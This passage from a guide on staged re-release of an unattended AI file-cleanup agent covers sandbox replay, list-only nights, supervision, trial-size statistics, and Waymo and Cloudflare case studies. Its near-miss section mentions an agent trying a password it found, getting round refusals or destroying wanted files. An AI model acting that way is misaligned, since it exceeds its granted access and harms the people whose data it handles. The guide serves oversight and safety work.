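IMDA also recommends defining which changes trigger a new review, but suggests that small refinements to a prompt may need only a light one. That seems too lenient for an unattended agent. Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's answers was also a small refinement, but the agent did worse on a later test. A light review might be enough for a spelling correction, but an instruction that changes what the agent does should cancel the record.

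The deletion service should enforce the expiry date itself, so that the agent can't move files on the ninety-first night.

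## Returning the system to unattended running in stages

The storage company's acceptance record is based on 40 clean nights, which the repaired agent has to complete before anyone lets it run alone. If the company brings the agent back in stages, the agent can complete those nights without moving any files.

In a staged release, operators first apply a change to a small share of the work and expand its use only if predefined checks pass. An agent that has recently destroyed files should start at an earlier stage, with work in which it can't destroy anything.

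### Five stages

Engineers first replay past jobs in a sandbox, as they would before switching models. The agent then works through the real folders each night, but its account can't move files, so it only produces a list of proposed moves. Staff check the list in the morning and carry out the moves they agree with. If they didn't carry them out, the agent would find the same unneeded files the next night, and 40 nights of lists would provide little more evidence than one.

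Checking the lists takes the most time. If one person needed a minute to check each run's proposals, checking 500 runs a night would take more than eight hours. The company could instead send each list to the people who use the folder, and plant a few wanted files in the lists to measure how many mistakes those people miss. If they miss half of the planted files, 40 nights of their checking should count as 20 nights of evidence.

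The lists can't show what the agent does when a move fails halfway, so the agent also needs a week of daytime runs, watched by an engineer who can stop it. It can then run alone on a tenth of the work. The company should choose that tenth at random from the folders whose files somebody could restore, because running the agent on only the tidiest folders would reveal little about how it handles the others.

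| Stage | Start when | Length | Stop if | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in a sandbox | The fix has passed its review | 300 past jobs, ten times each | The agent takes a severe action | Discard the sandbox and correct the fix |
| Lists only | The replay had no severe action and the assumption checks work | 40 nights | The agent lists a file that staff want | Discard the list and return to replay |
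| Acting under supervision | The lists were clean, the caps work and a test restore succeeded | Five working days, 50 runs a day | The engineer has to intervene | Move the day's files back and return to lists |
| Alone on a tenth of the work | Nobody had to intervene, the fallback tests passed and the owner has signed the acceptance record | 31 nights, 50 runs a night | A wanted file enters quarantine, a check fails or the agent tries to get round a refusal | Move the night's files back and return to supervision |
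| Wider use | The 31 nights were clean and staff asked for no unusual number of files back | Two weeks at 150 runs a night, then all 500 until the record expires | As in the previous stage | As in the previous stage |

The company should expect to go back at least once. If the agent still fails once in 10,000 runs, as the Good–Turing estimate suggested, it has only a 14% chance of completing 40 nights of lists without a mistake. Under the rule, the company will therefore often send back an agent whose average losses it would have accepted. But a mistake on a list costs almost nothing, so this is the cheapest stage at which to find another fault.

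Even without setbacks, the sequence takes about three months. A company that changes models every few months may never reach the last stage, and it could reasonably keep its agent on lists permanently.

### How many runs a trial needs

A trial is informative only if a bad agent would probably fail during it. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

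1 − (1 − p)^n

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure reaches 95% after 2,995 runs, which takes the storage agent six full nights. If the agent does only a tenth of its usual work each night, reaching 95% takes ten times as long.

| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Nights at 500 runs | Nights at 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 1 | 2 |
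| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 60 | 600 |

Running the agent on a small share of the work is a slow way to find rare failures, and it delays most of them rather than preventing them. Suppose staff check the results every morning and stop the agent after the first night with a failure. If 1 run in 1,000 fails, there would be an average of 1.27 faulty runs that night at full volume and 1.02 on a tenth of the work.

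Running only a small share of the workload protects much better against common failures than against rare ones. If a bad update makes one run in 20 fail, the full workload would produce about 25 faulty runs before anyone arrived in the morning, while a tenth of it would produce two or three. The company should look for rare mistakes in the lists, which cover all 500 runs.

### What a small trial can't reveal

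The agent completes 1,550 runs in 31 nights when handling a tenth of the work. A kind of folder that turns up once in 10,000 runs has a 14% chance of appearing in those runs.

Some faults appear only at full volume. When the agent does a tenth of the work, it moves about 400 files a night, which is far below the nightly cap of 6,000 and gives the storage provider no reason to slow its requests. Runs can also interfere with each other, as when one moves a file that another is copying. 500 runs form 124,750 pairs, but 50 runs form only 1,225, so a tenth of the work creates about a hundredth of the chances for a collision.

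Other harm takes time to appear, so the company should suspend permanent deletion until the trial ends. After that, it should rely on the longer quarantine for finance and legal files.

A two-week trial that starts on the 3rd of a month ends before the month-end, when accountants may create temporary copies that look like rubbish. A 31-night trial always includes a month-end but usually misses the year-end. To cover the year-end, engineers can replay last December's folders and have the agent go back to only listing files for deletion during the last week of the year.

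### Waymo's school-bus failures

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released a fix for a dangerous behaviour in November 2025, and a year later regulators were still asking whether it had worked. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that release, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

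The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped, then drove around the front of a bus near children getting off.

Waymo installed an update in stages between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of the software on 10 December. The update gave staying stopped for a bus priority over moving out of its way. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

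Installing the update in steps could have revealed little about whether it worked. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, when the fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If half the fleet had the update on average during the 12-day installation, the updated cars drove about 1.7 million miles. Even if the update did nothing, there was about a one in four chance that those cars would receive no citations.

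Austin's school district, Austin ISD, soon concluded that the update had failed. Its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo said on 5 November that the updates were in place. But according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, all 19 happened by 14 November. The five therefore happened while Waymo was still installing the update, perhaps in cars that didn't have it yet. To check this, an investigator would need to know each car's software version at the time. NHTSA has requested that information for incidents in a separate investigation.

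At least seven of the 19 violations were not among the 12 citations that Waymo attributed to the fault. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that Waymo's explanation doesn't fit many of the videos, in which the cars didn't visibly stop or even slow down. If so, the update removed only one of the causes.

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that two or three more violations followed. Testing in a car park can help engineers record how different buses' lights look, but it includes little of the traffic in which the cars had illegally passed buses.

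On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), doesn't yet give a probable cause. Still, a software update that makes a car wait for school buses can't correct a remote assistant's wrong answer. Operators who bring back a system that relies on remote assistants need to test the assistants too.

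Austin had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about eight hours each school day. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its updates sufficient and refused to suspend service. Waymo also said its cars had 12 times fewer pedestrian-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is an average over all kinds of driving, and Koopman points out that most of Waymo's miles came from earlier software. It was therefore weak evidence about how the cars would behave around school buses after a change that had made them worse there.

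Waymo did restrict its cars after later faults, while permanent remedies were still in development. According to NHTSA, it had tightened their weather limits by April 2026 because they might drive into floodwater, and it also restricted freeway driving because they might enter closed construction zones. Both restrictions moved the cars back a stage, and Waymo could have done the same around school buses.

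On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo had finished the update, so the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Opening the inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

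### Comparing counts before and after a fix

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though NHTSA says most of them came after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 19 incidents in the 13 school weeks before a fix and 21 in the 30 school weeks after it. Most came afterwards, but the weekly rate fell by about half. The real figures aren't public because NHTSA marked its total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

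A fair comparison has to allow for how much the cars drove and how hard people looked:

incidents found = rate × exposure × share found

Suppose a city finds 20 incidents before a fix and 20 after. If the cars drove twice as many miles after the fix, and the city found every incident in that period but only half of them before, the actual rate per mile fell by three quarters.

Counting the times a car met a stopped school bus would measure exposure better than counting miles, because a car meets no school buses at 3 a.m. or during the summer holidays. Comparisons per vehicle are worse than comparisons per mile, because they ignore that a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. On that basis, School Transportation News calculated that Waymo's vehicles passed buses illegally 65 times as often as ordinary ones, while Koopman's rougher figures suggest about 12 times.

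The share of violations found can change just as much. Austin's bus drivers hadn't reported any Waymo violations, and the district checked its footage only after the Atlanta incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. NHTSA later asked Waymo for every alleged violation it knew of, which could include some that no camera recorded.

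Austin is a good place for a comparison because all 519 of its buses have cameras, and the district could review old footage. It found 19 violations in the 12.5 weeks to 14 November, or 1.5 a week. By mid-January it had found five more, or about 0.6 a week. But if schools were closed for three of those weeks, the later rate was about 0.9 per school week. Even if the true rate hadn't changed, a count that low would occur about one time in five. The early record therefore couldn't establish that the fix had helped.

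Waymo's later record may be much better. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a violation in Austin on 25 March. Between then and early November there were perhaps 20 school weeks. If every violation in Austin led to a citation, zero citations in 20 weeks would give an upper bound on the violation rate of 3/20, or 0.15 a week, a tenth of the original rate. Later changes might account for more of that improvement than the November update. The claim of no citations comes from Waymo, and a car that passes a bus without a camera will seldom be cited.

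### Cloudflare's changes to its release process

Cloudflare already released software gradually before its two outages in late 2025, but the configuration changes that caused the outages reached its whole network almost at once. InfoQ (2026) describes the company's plan to release configuration changes the same way as software, with checks at each step and automatic rollback.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that this work was complete. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, sends it to a growing part of the network, monitors the effects and reverses it if something goes wrong. Engineers can use it for data files like the one involved in November's outage and for switches like the one involved in December's. If a new file is unreadable, the software now keeps using the last good one where possible.

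Cloudflare has also divided Workers, its service for running customers' programs, into separate copies for different groups of customers. Updates reach free customers first, so they take most of the risk. The company started more than 50 of these gradual releases in one week, which suggests that they don't have to be rare.

Rollback works only if engineers can reach the controls. Cloudflare's staff used the company's own security products to get into its systems, so a network-wide outage could lock them out. Cloudflare has built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised emergency procedures in April 2026.

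Configuration changes now go out gradually "in most cases", but not all, and Cloudflare is still extending the division by customer group to other systems. Its claim that the new process would have avoided both outages is plausible, since a file that crashed the first few servers would go no further. But this claim covers only two known failures. Cloudflare reported that in January 2026, while the programme was under way, an automated error in a routing policy made a router in Miami announce internet routes that it shouldn't have.

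### Urgent security changes

Security teams sometimes have a good reason to release a change everywhere at once, as Cloudflare did with the bot-detection file that caused its November outage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an urgent change has a 1 in 500 chance of breaking every customer's service, at a cost of $5 million. Releasing it everywhere at once then costs $10,000 on average. If running it on 1% of the network for an hour first would reveal the fault, the average cost falls to $100. Waiting the hour is worthwhile unless attacks during it would cost more than $9,900. A severe attack might cost more, but even five minutes on 1% of the network would expose a change that crashes servers immediately.

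The storage company has an easier choice because its agent can stop. If a password leaks, engineers should replace it everywhere at once and keep the agent off that night. They can then bring the agent back gradually without leaving the old password in use.

### Restoring supervision after a near miss

A near miss is a harmful action that a barrier or a person stopped, or that did no damage only by luck. An ordinary refusal, where the agent asks for a folder it may not open, is refused and goes on to the next one, isn't a near miss because the system is working as planned. But if the agent tries a password it found, or a run reaches its cap while moving files people still want, the company should restore supervision before the next run, even if nothing was lost.

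Near misses give an early estimate of real losses. If the deletion service blocks 90% of the agent's wrong moves and blocked three last month, about one gets through every three months.

If engineers find a cause outside the agent, such as a mislabelled folder, they can correct it and end supervision after five more clean days. If they can't explain the near miss within two working days, the agent should go back to lists, because a supervisor wouldn't know what to watch for. If they repair the agent, the repair needs its own tests.

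### Which tests to repeat after a change

After a change, the agent should go back to the earliest stage whose result the change could have altered. Most of the changes below also cancel the acceptance record, so the agent can't move files on its own until the owner signs a new one.

| Change | Evidence it cancels | Stage to return to |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The replay and all clean runs, which came from the old model | Replay |
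| Repair to instructions or scripts | The count of clean runs | Replay, including variations on the failure |
| Updated tool or storage interface | Assumption checks, fallback tests and clean runs that used the old version | Lists, then supervision, since recorded responses in a replay won't contain the new behaviour |
| Wider permission | The review of effective permissions | Lists, with a separate count of clean runs for the new folders |
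| Removed permission | Tests of refused actions and clean runs that used the permission | One night of lists, then supervision |
| New data source | Assumption checks on the data and clean runs that relied on the old source | Lists |
| Heavier workload | Cap settings, alarm ranges and evidence that runs don't collide | The largest workload that has run cleanly, then wider use |
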